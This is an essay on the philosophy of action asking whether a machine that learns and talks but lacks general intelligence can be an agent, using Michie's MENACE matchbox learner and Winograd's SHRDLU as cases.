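# Can a robot that learns and talks but lacks general intelligence be an agent?

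## What the question means: agency, learning, language and general intelligence

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to or through. Adult humans are agents, and most philosophers would now add at least some animals. Machines are harder to classify. Some improve with experience and talk with people, yet have nothing like general intelligence, the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including unfamiliar ones. Philosophers, computer scientists and courts disagree on whether such a machine acts or people only act through it.

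Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner accepts spoken requests. In its first week it bumps around the flat and builds up a floor plan, and after that it takes shorter routes. When somebody tells it to clean the kitchen, it replies "Cleaning the kitchen", drives there and starts. If somebody tells it to water the plants, it does nothing useful. When the kitchen is clean an hour later, one can say that the robot cleaned it, or that the householder cleaned it with the robot, as they might have with a mop. Which description is right depends on what "agent" means and on what the robot lacks when it lacks "general intelligence", and people use both terms in several ways.

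### Three uses of "agent"

Computer scientists use the word "agent" most loosely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook (1995 edition) counts as an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors, such as motors. A thermostat meets this definition, and so does the vacuum cleaner. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists it with six others from the field. Some of these are stricter, and they differ over goals. Franklin and Graesser (1997) require an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) requires only that it meet its "design objectives". The vacuum cleaner clearly has a design objective, but it is much less clear that it has an agenda of its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer to grade systems on several dimensions, an approach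 discussed later for robots directed by language models. They do not require humanlike mental states, and give the example of a robot that can find its way round a room without having humanlike beliefs about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry explains that, in a very broad sense, agency is nearly everywhere, because anything that causes a change acts on something. Philosophers usually use the word in a narrower sense, which owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. Both took intentional action as the basic case and took acting intentionally to be acting for a reason. In this sense, an agent is anything that can do things for reasons.

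In the moral and legal sense, an agent is someone whom others can hold responsible. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium at which philosophers and AI researchers compared their vocabularies. There, Alexis Morin-Martel drew on the philosopher P. F. Strawson for the idea that ordinary social life depends on treating one another as answerable, as people who can explain themselves and apologise. People do not treat a vacuum cleaner this way. In a more technical legal sense, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, as an attorney does for a client. A robot that cleans on request somewhat resembles this kind of agent, but unlike the robot, an attorney has obligations to the client and can breach them.

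Even an animal can be an agent in one of these senses but not another. A cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry), but nobody holds the cat legally responsible. At the symposium, Jeff Sebo proposed sorting agency into levels for roughly this reason. In his scheme, minimal agency requires goal-directed and adaptive behaviour, intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the capacity to reflect on these and revise them. He tied responsibility and moral status mainly to the intentional and rational levels.

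The dispute over whether machines can be agents is mostly about the philosophical sense of "agent". Computer scientists have stipulated a definition for their own use, and people ordinarily blame only what they already believe has acted.

### Acting for a reason

According to the standard theory of action, which descends from Davidson, something acts when its own beliefs, desires and intentions cause and explain its behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. The desire gives him a goal, and the belief connects that goal to the trip. But Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, which would explain the trip equally well. If he in fact went for the haircut, Davidson argued, the difference can only be that the desire and belief about the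 haircut caused him to go and those about the soda did not.

Later philosophers added intentions to the account, since a person who wants clean teeth won't go to the dentist until they intend to go. Anscombe took an action to be intentional if the agent could answer a certain question "Why?" about it, and she did not base her account on causes. Her test has an obvious application to machines that talk, and the program SHRDLU will serve as the example.

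Davidson saw that acting intentionally takes more than having a belief and a desire that cause a movement. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. They must therefore cause the movement in the right way, and one popular proposal is that the desire must keep guiding the movement while it happens.

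A machine can fairly easily satisfy the causal half of this theory. States inside the vacuum cleaner, such as a stored map and a target location, cause its movements and continue to guide them. For example, it drives round a chair placed in its way. It is hard to establish that the stored map is a belief and the target a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory are realists on this point, meaning they think it correct to speak of beliefs and desires only where the right internal states, with the right content, are present.

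On this conception, an agent can do something by accident only if it also does something on purpose. Somebody who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar without meaning to has still performed the action of alerting the burglar, because turning on the light was intentional. Similarly, if the robot wakes the baby while cleaning, it has done so by accident only if there was something it did on purpose. If the robot cannot act intentionally, the baby's waking is just an effect of the machine running.

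### Is it an agent, and which of its movements are actions?

Philosophers of action have mostly started with healthy adults and asked which of their movements are actions. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that this skips the prior problem of agenthood, which is whether a system can act at all. The problem of action is which parts of the system's behaviour are exercises of its agency. For example, raising a hand to greet a friend is an action, but when the same hand goes up because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain, the movement is something that happens to the person. This contrast works because nobody doubts that the person can act.

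We can easily draw a similar-looking line for the vacuum cleaner, between driving to the kitchen by a learned route and spinning on the spot because a circuit has failed. Wong considers nearly this case, contrasting a learned output with one caused by a glitch, and denies that being able to draw the line shows the learned output to be active in any substantial way. We can also distinguish a washing machine's washing from its breaking down. So when we doubt whether something is an agent, we have to settle that before we call its behaviour action, although we cannot settle it without some idea of which behaviours would count as actions.

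How would one decide it? Wong distinguishes two approaches. A researcher who takes the architectural approach works like a physiologist: start from systems that are clearly agents, find out how they are organised, and see whether the candidate has anything comparable. Theories of very different kinds fall under this heading, and they disagree about which feature of the organisation matters:

- Most philosophers in the tradition of Anscombe and Davidson look for a faculty of reason.
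- Physiologists look for central control. An action is flexible and involves the whole organism, whereas a reflex is inflexible and runs off at the periphery.
- Some biologically minded theorists look for life, or something close to it, meaning a system whose goals arise from the work of keeping itself going.

The vacuum cleaner fares differently on each. It has no faculty of reason in any ordinary sense. Its central processor coordinates the wheels, brush and sensors, which is at least analogous to central control. It is not alive, though it returns to its charger when the battery runs low, and it is debatable whether that is a faint form of self-maintenance.

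The behavioural approach sets aside a system's internal workings and considers whether it behaves like an agent. One example is Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test for thinking through conversation, though Wong thinks that passing for human is more than agency requires. Another is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational and as having beliefs and desires. We do not need the stance for a thermostat, because we can predict its behaviour well enough from knowing what it is for. On Dennett's view, a system really does have beliefs and desires if the stance reveals patterns in its behaviour that we would miss by knowing only its physics and design.

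Wong argues that architectural tests tend to be chauvinistic, because they favour whatever is built like the agents we started from, and that behavioural tests count too many things as agents. People readily see agency even in moving geometric figures, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. Wong also thinks that behaviour cannot settle the question. If we found that nothing in a system's organisation could plausibly support agency, we would stop calling it an agent, however well it had behaved. He concludes that any sound verdict has to draw on both kinds of evidence. That seems right as a method, but it leaves open what to do when the two conflict, as they often do with machines.

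### What learning and talking add

Learning is relevant to agency because it distinguishes the robot's behavior from a reflex. The robot changes its route to the kitchen according to what it has encountered on the way, whereas a knee kicks the same way every time the hammer strikes it. This difference carries some weight in favor of agency on the physiologists' criterion.

Talking bears on agency because, as Wong recalls, the prevailing view in philosophy used to be that action requires reason and reason requires language. Davidson held a version of this view, on which only creatures with linguistic competence have beliefs and desires. Philosophers have recently attacked the view for excluding dogs and infants. It also has an odd consequence for machines, because a robot that talks seems to meet a requirement that a dog does not. Whether the robot does meet it depends on whether language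 means producing fitting words or understanding them.

The question may also contradict itself. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence, including W. F. Dearborn's: "The capacity to learn or to profit by experience." By that definition, any machine that learns has some intelligence. Anyone who says that the vacuum cleaner learns but has no intelligence must be using a different definition.

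### Three readings of "no intelligence"

There are at least three such senses, and people who deny intelligence to machines slide between them.

On the mildest reading, a machine that "lacks general intelligence" can do a few things, perhaps very well, but nothing else. This is the phrase's strict meaning, and it plainly applies to the vacuum cleaner.

A stronger claim is that the machine gives fitting responses without any understanding of what the words or the situation mean. John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which belongs in a discussion of SHRDLU, is the classic case for this claim about computers in general. In principle, a system could have either generality or understanding without the other. It might respond well to almost anything and understand none of it, or understand one small subject and nothing else.

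The strongest claim is that the machine has no mind, meaning that it has no beliefs, desires or intentions, whatever its behaviour suggests. Anandi Hattiangadi took this position on large language models at the symposium that Facal describes, and called them statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data. Other people use "no mind" to mean no conscious experience. That is a different claim, since the standard theory of action is about beliefs, desires and intentions and does not obviously require conscious experience.

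Only the generality reading has a well-known mathematical treatment. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condense the experts' definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to consensus.

To make it exact, Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation together with a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. The agent's goal is simply to collect as much reward as possible. What earns reward depends on the environment, so it might be winning a game or reaching a kitchen. An agent's intelligence is then the total reward that it can expect in each possible environment, added up over all of them, with simple environments counting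 for more than complicated ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent, which is just a rule that gives the probability of each next action given everything that has happened so far. $E$ contains every environment $\mu$ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

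Specialists score very poorly on this measure. Suppose, hypothetically, that the shortest program describing chess were 1,000 bits long. Flawless chess would then add at most $2^{-1000}$ to a machine's score, whereas earning half the available reward in a single five-bit environment would add 1/64. Legg and Hutter give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation, picks the best-looking action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random. An agent that always acts at random ranks lowest among agents that are not trying to do badly. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, ranks highest. The scores themselves are also incomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a purely theoretical definition that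 covers agents from the simplest reactive ones to optimal ones, but is unsuited to evaluating real agents directly.

Something must already be an agent to be scored on that scale, and an agent can score close to zero. So this definition does not support the argument that the vacuum cleaner has too little general intelligence to be an agent.

Legg and Hutter's framework doesn't support the other side either. "Agent" here means whatever occupies the part of the diagram that actions come out of. Legg and Hutter say this could be a human pushing buttons or an algorithm that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$, and such an algorithm has no reasons for printing the next digit. They also place the goal outside the agent. They concede that in humans something internal, such as pain, acts as the reward signal. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the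 time, which would make the framework meaningless. They say a more accurate version would have a separate goal system that judged the state of the environment and rewarded the agent accordingly, but they think it is enough to treat that system as part of the environment. This is harmless for their purpose, but the philosophical dispute is about whether the robot has any ends of its own, and their framework leaves that out.

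Neither a high nor a low score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence would settle whether the robot is an agent. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of ready-made answers could be extremely intelligent by their measure, and they don't mind because they care about what works. Xabier Barandiaran, who ties agency to self-maintenance, went further at the symposium and described present AI as intelligence without agency.

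In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter treat understanding as implicit in their definition of intelligence, as one of the capacities that help an agent succeed. If understanding improves performance anywhere, the score already reflects it, and if it doesn't, they do not see how one would define it. Searle's followers will reject this view, but anyone who accepts it will regard the understanding reading as part of the generality reading.

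### The argument against

The main argument that such a machine does not act runs through all of these notions. Wong reports it as an objection that derives from Searle and rests on the standard models of agency. In steps:

1. To act is to do something for a reason.
2. Only something that understands can have reasons, because it has to grasp its situation and what its behaviour would bring about.
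3. Only something with intelligence can understand.
4. The machine has no intelligence.
5. Therefore the machine does not act.

Wong combines steps 2 and 3 and speaks of "some intelligence or understanding". Separating them helps because the argument is valid only if "intelligence" means the same in steps 3 and 4, and each of the three readings makes the argument depend mainly on a different step.

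If "no intelligence" means no generality, step 4 is true of the vacuum cleaner and hardly anyone will dispute it. The argument then depends on step 3, which now means that nothing without general intelligence understands anything. A defender could say that understanding what a kitchen is involves knowing indefinitely many things about food, floors and people, so nothing can understand only kitchens. An opponent will reply that it is possible to understand just a little, and that an animal can understand where its food is without understanding much else.

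If lacking general intelligence means understanding nothing, step 3 becomes trivial and the dispute moves to step 4, because the claim that the machine understands nothing needs its own evidence or argument. Step 2 is also open to dispute, since someone might think that a very simple creature has reasons to flee or feed without understanding them.

If lacking general intelligence means having no mind, the argument doesn't need steps 2 and 3. On the standard theory, reasons for action consist of beliefs and desires, so a thing without either has no reasons. Step 4 is again open to dispute, this time between realists about belief and people who side with Dennett.

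Step 1 is open to objection on every reading. Tyler Burge has argued that some single-celled organisms may have a primitive kind of agency, in which action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism and need not involve reasons. Defenders of the standard theory can accept this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they can treat the theory as an account of one central kind of agency, the intentional kind, and allow that there are simpler kinds. But then step 1 holds only of intentional action, and the argument shows only that the vacuum cleaner did not clean the kitchen intentionally.

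## A learning machine made of matchboxes: MENACE

If some kinds of agency are simpler than intentional agency, a machine might achieve one of them just by learning. MENACE (the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine) is a good test case because it learns but does not talk, and anyone can open it and see everything it has learned. Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, built it from matchboxes and coloured beads in the early 1960s. It only plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), so it clearly lacks general intelligence, and few people would say it has understanding or a mind.

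### How the matchboxes learn

MENACE always moves first. Each position it can face on its turn has a matchbox with the position drawn on the front, and rotations and reflections of a position share one box. Michie's *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963) gives the number of boxes as 287. Oliver Child, a school student who rebuilt the machine, gives 304 in his Chalkdust article *Menace*, but the difference does not affect how the machine works.

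Each bead's colour stands for a square. To make MENACE's move, a person finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The beads run down to a V-shaped partition, and the person marks a nought in the square that matches the colour of the first bead to arrive there.

An empty board has only three distinct moves (a corner, a side or the centre), since the other squares are equivalent to one of these. The opening box starts with four beads for each. Boxes for the second move start with three beads for each available move, those for the third with two and those for the fourth with one. The fifth move needs no box because only one square is left.

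After each game the person adjusts every box that the machine used. For a win, each box gains three extra beads of the colour that came out of it. For a draw it gains one, and for a loss it forfeits the bead that came out. If a box held $n$ beads, $b$ of them in the colour played, the chance of the same move next time changes from $b/n$ to

$$\frac{b+3}{n+3}\ \text{after a win},\qquad \frac{b+1}{n+1}\ \text{after a draw},\qquad \frac{b-1}{n-1}\ \text{after a loss}.$$

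Suppose MENACE opens in the centre in its first two games, winning the first and losing the second. The opening box then changes like this:

| Opening box | Corner beads | Side beads | Centre beads | Chance of opening in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4/12, or 33% |
| After the win | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7/15, or 47% |
| After the loss | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6/14, or 43% |

The same results have much bigger effects on a box for the fourth move. With three squares left and one bead for each, a win raises the chance of repeating the move from 1/3 to 2/3. A loss reduces it to zero, so MENACE never makes that move from that position again. Michie wanted late moves to change fastest because a later move is more likely to be responsible for the result. But a good opening move still loses a bead whenever a later mistake loses the game, and this evens out only over many games.

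### How much it improved

Michie first ran a tournament between MENACE and a human opponent, then simulated the essentials of the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer at about a game a second. When both sides moved at random, the opening player won about twice as often as the other. Two learning players reached a near-expert level after a few hundred games.

Learning against an opponent that moved at random went less well. Michie made two such runs with the opening player learning, and neither produced infallible play. He thought the rewards and punishments were almost certainly too strong, so that the program "jumped to premature conclusions" and never fully got rid of them. Child's program had similar trouble. After hundreds of games against random play, it sometimes made irrational moves, because its opponent had often failed to block it, letting bad moves win. When he trained it against a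 perfect strategy, it lost so often that some boxes, including the opening box, ran out of beads, and the machine has to resign when the box for the current position is empty. He added more beads to the opening box, which slowed learning.

So MENACE does improve, by learning which moves have worked against a particular opponent. These are the best moves only if the opponent exploits bad ones.

### An agent at one level of description

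Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed criteria for agency that a machine can meet without having any mental states. In the very broad sense of the word even an earthquake is an agent, so they add three requirements:

- *Interactivity*: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without this being a direct response to something outside it.
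- *Adaptability*: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

An ordinary thermostat is interactive but meets neither of the other two conditions. A thermostat that could revise its own criteria for switching on the heating would meet all three.

Floridi and Sanders apply these criteria only relative to a level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer chooses to attend to. An owner, a mechanic and an insurer who discuss the same car attend to different features of it and so describe it differently, without contradicting one another. Floridi has worked through MENACE itself at three such levels:

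1. Someone who watches a single game sees MENACE respond to its opponent, so it is interactive. It also counts as autonomous, since nothing visible in the game fixes which move it will make. But one game cannot reveal any learning, so it is not adaptable.
2. Someone who watches a whole tournament can tell from the results that MENACE's way of choosing moves has changed. At this level it meets all three criteria and is an agent.
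3. Someone who can also see inside the boxes, and knows the instructions for using them, finds that MENACE is not adaptable after all and so not an agent.

The third verdict is surprising because the machine stops counting as an agent when we see more of it. To the tournament watcher, the rule for opening the game seems to have changed from "centre one time in three" to "centre nearly half the time". With the box open, we can see that the rule has always been to shake the box and play the colour that comes out. Only the number of beads has changed, and that number is now part of the machine's visible state.

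This objection to MENACE would apply to anything that learns by a regular process. If a neuroscientist could see every connection in a chess player's brain and knew the laws by which the connections change, she could also describe the player's learning as a change of state under fixed laws. If the player is still an agent, then opening the boxes has not shown that MENACE isn't one. Likewise, MENACE's success at the tournament level is only weak evidence that it acts, because that evidence depends on the observer not looking inside.

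Floridi defends the tournament level partly by arguing that a description which hides the code is appropriate for users of commercial software, who normally cannot read it. That may be a sensible way to decide how users should treat a program, but it would be odd if a company could stop its program from being an agent by publishing the code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a related objection, based on the difference between the user's view of a program and the designer's. It argues that if a program runs on a table of instructions it cannot modify, the designer's view distinguishes it from a human being. On this argument, the program is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. MENACE is an intermediate case, because play modifies the beads but not the rules for adding and removing them.

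### Who makes the move?

The autonomy criterion poses a problem for MENACE, which does nothing until someone shakes a matchbox. During a game, a person, who is often also playing crosses, finds the box, draws the bead, marks the nought and later adjusts the beads.

On the standard theory of action, marking the nought is the operator's action. The operator wants to run the machine correctly and believes that a gold bead stands for the centre, and this desire and belief cause the hand to move. But they do not explain why MENACE played the centre rather than a corner, because the operator would have marked a corner if a white bead had come out. The number of beads of each colour explains why the centre was more likely. The operator may never have counted the beads and, if also playing crosses, may even have hoped for a different one.

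Michie's computer simulation played both sides without anyone drawing beads, so this kind of play does not require a human hand. One could therefore describe the operator as MENACE's motor. But this shows only that the operator does not choose the moves, not that MENACE does. Likewise, if friends roll a die to settle where they will eat, neither the friends nor the die has chosen the restaurant.

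MENACE differs from a die in one respect, which is that the odds in its matchboxes change depending on how earlier moves turned out. The case for calling MENACE an agent rests almost entirely on this difference.

### Dretske: learning and the content of a belief

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning makes exactly this sort of difference. He held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only learning can put thought in charge. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions. A system's output is an action if an internal state causes it by a route that the system has learned, where:

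1. states of that type correlate with some feature of the environment;
2. the system learns to produce outputs of that type when it is in such a state; and
3. it learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

When a bird sees red pellets, its visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks, finds the pellets palatable, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske would say that the state now represents red pellets, and that a bird in that state believes there are red pellets in front of it. The belief causes the pecking because of what it is about, since the bird would not have learned to peck in that state if the state had not accompanied red pellets. This would help with the earlier doubt about whether a robot vacuum cleaner's stored map is a belief. To be one, the map would need to have gained its control over the wheels through learning, because of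 what it indicates.

On Dretske's theory, MENACE's bead counts correspond to the bird's learned link between seeing and pecking, rather than to a belief. The selection of a particular box corresponds to the bird's visual state, and it correlates with the position on the board. MENACE learns to play certain squares when that box is in use, partly because of this correlation. If the operator picked boxes at random, no box would come to favour the moves that suit its own position. So MENACE seems to meet all three conditions if the operator counts as part of it, since the matchboxes on their own cannot detect anything about the board.

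Even then, only some of its moves would be actions in Dretske's sense. After MENACE opens in the centre and wins once, the opening box holds fifteen beads, twelve supplied by Michie and three added for the win. MENACE could have played any of the original twelve without learning, so learning accounts for only about one move in five from that box. This share grows as the machine plays more games. Removing beads after losses complicates the count, but it also makes learning matter more.

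Daniel Dennett objected to Dretske that it isn't clear why learning should be essential, when evolution or a designer could produce the same arrangement. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, thermostats and plants would qualify as agents. Dretske's example of a plant was the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so it must have an internal state that correlates with the season. But Butlin does not think this reply fully justifies the requirement, and MENACE illustrates why the requirement is hard to accept. If an expert filled a second set of boxes by hand with exactly the beads that a trained machine has, the two sets would play equally well, with the same odds in every position, yet on Dretske's theory only the trained set could act.

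### Butlin: learning what leads to what

Butlin accepts the learning requirement, but he thinks Dretske's theory still counts too many things as agents. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet receives an image and assigns a probability to each category. The training procedure then compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the network. Patterns of activity that correlate with pandas come to cause the output "panda" because they correlate with pandas. This meets Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

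What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is any sensitivity to where its outputs lead. It learns by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the right answer and an output has no effect on the next input. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, a number that may be zero for a long time, and its outputs affect what it encounters next. To do well it usually has to learn that some outputs are worth producing for what they make possible later. Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if:

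1. it has come, at least partly by learning, to respond to different inputs with different outputs; and
2. the process that brought this about is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that its function is to promote a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

A common way to meet the second condition is Q-learning, in which the system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward it can expect in total after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it shifts that estimate in the direction of the error

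$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. An action that earns nothing immediately can therefore gain value by leading to a situation from which rewards are available, and over many rounds the credit passes back to earlier and earlier actions.

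MENACE uses a simpler method. It waits until the game is over and then gives every move the same credit or blame. But Butlin also discusses Monte Carlo control, which likewise waits until the end of an episode. It then averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation, and favours the actions with the higher averages. Although the system never represents which situation an action leads to, Butlin still considers the method sufficient for agency, because where an action leads affects how much reward follows it, and this affects what the system learns.

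The same reasoning seems to cover MENACE, though Butlin does not discuss it. When MENACE opens in the centre and goes on to win, the operator adds more centre beads to the opening box, and the opening move affects the result partly by determining which positions come up later. If the same reasoning applies, MENACE is an agent on Butlin's account, again counting the operator as part of it. A single matchbox whose rewards each depended on just one bead drawn would not be an agent. It would face what computer scientists call a bandit problem, after the slot machine, in which the system only has to find the most rewarding option and its choices do not change the situation it faces. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are generally not agents.

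Butlin's account also differs from Floridi and Sanders's about a machine that has finished learning. If the operator stops adding and removing beads, MENACE is no longer adaptable and so fails their criteria. Butlin would still count it as an agent, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning. Because he puts this emphasis on history, he accepts that a system trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner perfectly would not be an agent. He would presumably say the same of the boxes that the expert filled by hand.

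None of this gives MENACE reasons in the sense the argument against machine agency requires. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He distinguishes this from acting for reasons, which he thinks we may reasonably attribute to systems that search ahead using a model of their environment. A chess program that learned such a model and compared the likely results of its possible moves might qualify. MENACE has no model of the game and never looks ahead. It favours the centre because playing there has tended to precede wins, but nothing in the boxes represents winning or connects the centre with it. Dretske's theory is more generous, since it allows a belief wherever learning has put an indicator in control, but MENACE would then believe only that the board is in a certain position.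 The standard theory also requires a desire, and the nearest thing to one is the rule for adding beads, which the operator applies from outside the boxes.

### The octopus's arm

Critics have also attacked Floridi and Sanders's criteria by finding something that meets them and isn't an agent. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca proposes the arm of an octopus. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes and can sense and move for up to three hours. When an octopus brings food to its mouth, the arm's own nerves determine where it should bend, without input from the brain.

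Figà-Talamanca argues that the arm is interactive, since it senses and handles objects; autonomous, since it can move without instructions from the brain; and adaptable, since it stores patterns of movement that the animal has probably acquired through experience. But he denies that it is an agent. Suppose a severed arm made the same movements as in fetching food, with the same nerve activity. With no mouth to bring the food to, we could not say whether it was fetching the food, inspecting it or only twitching. The movement counts as fetching because of its role in the life of the whole animal. Similarly, he says, a self-driving car's software is driving only as part of a journey that somebody has decided to make. Both lack what he calls functional unity, which requires a system to generate its own goals as well as pursue them.

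One might reply that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship, and sailors are agents. Figà-Talamanca answers that we can still describe what each sailor does as intentional in isolation, which we cannot do for a compass. This is plausible for the compass but less so for the arm or MENACE, because whether we can describe their behaviour as purposeful in isolation is the point in dispute.

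Floridi and Sanders could dispute whether the arm is adaptable. The evidence that it stores learned patterns is indirect, and even if it does, the octopus may have learned them before the arm was severed. Nobody has shown that a severed arm learns anything in its last three hours. This reply might well work for the octopus arm, but the criteria would still admit any body part that does learn by itself.

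Their better reply is that the objection takes the criteria out of context. Figà-Talamanca reads them as internal properties that make a system an agent however anyone describes it, whereas Floridi and Sanders say that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction. They can therefore accept without contradiction that the arm is an agent to an observer who attends only to the arm, and part of an agent to one who attends to the whole octopus. Floridi likewise counts companies as agents, although their employees are agents too.

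This reply saves the criteria but makes meeting them less significant. If an octopus's arm is an agent at some level, then we learn little about whether MENACE acts, in the sense that philosophers disagree about, from its being an agent at the tournament level. To get further, we would have to say which level is the right one. Floridi argues that some levels are better than others, and that we can rank the resulting descriptions by criteria such as how informative they are and how well they fit the data. For fetching, the description of the whole octopus is clearly better. For MENACE, the most informative description is probably the one that includes the beads, because looking into the box gives the exact odds of the next move, which a spectator could only estimate from many games. But MENACE is not an agent at that level. Floridi and Sanders could say that the best level depends on the observer's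 purpose, and an opponent who cannot open the boxes has good reason to treat MENACE as a player that learns. That is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it makes agency depend partly on what the observer needs. Floridi has since defended a broader thesis, that AI is agency without intelligence, which comes up again with chatbots.

Butlin, by contrast, attributes goals to whole systems that interact with an environment over time and learn from the resulting feedback. On his account, the natural candidate for having the goal of fetching food is the octopus, not its arm, because the food is a reward for the animal. Butlin says it would be some evidence for his view if most animals turned out to be agents and most of their parts did not.

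On his view MENACE would have a goal too, roughly to win or at least draw. The goal comes entirely from the rule for adding and removing beads, which Michie chose. If he had reversed it, adding beads for losses and removing them for wins, the same boxes would have learned to lose. Figà-Talamanca would conclude that the goal was never MENACE's own. But an octopus didn't choose to find food rewarding either, so coming from somewhere else can't be enough to show that a goal isn't a system's own. Those who tie agency to self-maintenance would add that an octopus has to eat to stay alive, so its goal serves the octopus itself. A losing MENACE does eventually run out of beads and stop playing, but only because somebody following Michie's rules takes them out.

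## A program that could say why it acted: SHRDLU and the Chinese Room

Unlike MENACE, SHRDLU could explain its moves in English when asked. Terry Winograd wrote the program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970. It controlled a simulated robot arm that stacked toy blocks and pyramids on a table and put them into a box. A person typed commands and questions on a teletype and watched the arm on a television screen. Winograd described the program in his doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program* (1970), and more briefly in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973).

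SHRDLU learned only what people told it. When it replied that it did not know the word "steeple", the person explained that a steeple is a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and then told it to build one. It cleared the top of a large green cube and stacked up two green cubes and a red pyramid, although nobody had written instructions for building steeples. But MENACE learns only from success and failure, and Winograd describes nothing in SHRDLU that would let either change how it acted later. Butlin's account of agency requires that kind of learning, so on that account SHRDLU is not an agent, however well it plans. Any argument that it is an agent has to rest on its plans and its answers.

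### From a sentence to a movement

Winograd deliberately limited SHRDLU to a world of blocks, where he could write down much of the knowledge that mattered, because people use too much knowledge in ordinary conversation for anyone to write it all down. For example, if Sam and Bill want to take the girls to the movies but "they" have no money, we know that "they" are Sam and Bill because whoever does the inviting usually pays.

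Suppose someone types "pick up a big red block" while the hand is holding a pyramid. The program gets from the sentence to a movement roughly as follows:

1. The parser works out the grammar. The sentence is a command, and "a big red block" is the thing to pick up.
2. The semantic routines turn the words into instructions. "A big red block" becomes a search through the program's list of facts for something that is a block, red and big. The word "a" allows any such block, whereas "the" calls for a particular one. When somebody typed "grasp the pyramid" with three pyramids on the table, the program replied that it did not understand which one they meant.
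3. The planner makes grasping the block its goal and checks for obstacles. The hand is full, so the planner adds the goal of getting rid of the pyramid, which requires further goals.

Winograd prints the stack of goals for a case like this. If B1 is the block and B2 the pyramid, it reads:

- grasp B1
- get rid of B2
- put B2 on the table
- put B2 at a particular empty spot
- move the hand to the right position for that spot

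Each goal serves the one above it, and movement starts at the bottom.

SHRDLU switches back and forth between its parser, semantic routines and planner. Given "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the parser first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object. The list of facts contained no blue pyramid on a block, so the parser went back and treated "on the block in the box" as the place to put the pyramid.

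### Answering "Why?"

In the conversation that Winograd published, the person asked the program why it had picked up a certain green pyramid, and kept asking why after each answer. The program said it had picked up the pyramid to get rid of it, had got rid of it to clean off the red cube, and had cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green one. It had done that to stack up those two cubes and a large red block, and it said it had stacked them "because you asked me to."

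The program can give these answers because it keeps selected parts of its goal structure in memory. To answer a "why" question, it finds the goal one level up and puts it into English. To answer a "how" question, it lists the goals one level down. Above the topmost goal there is only the user's command. Winograd wrote that this gave the system "some understanding of its own motives".

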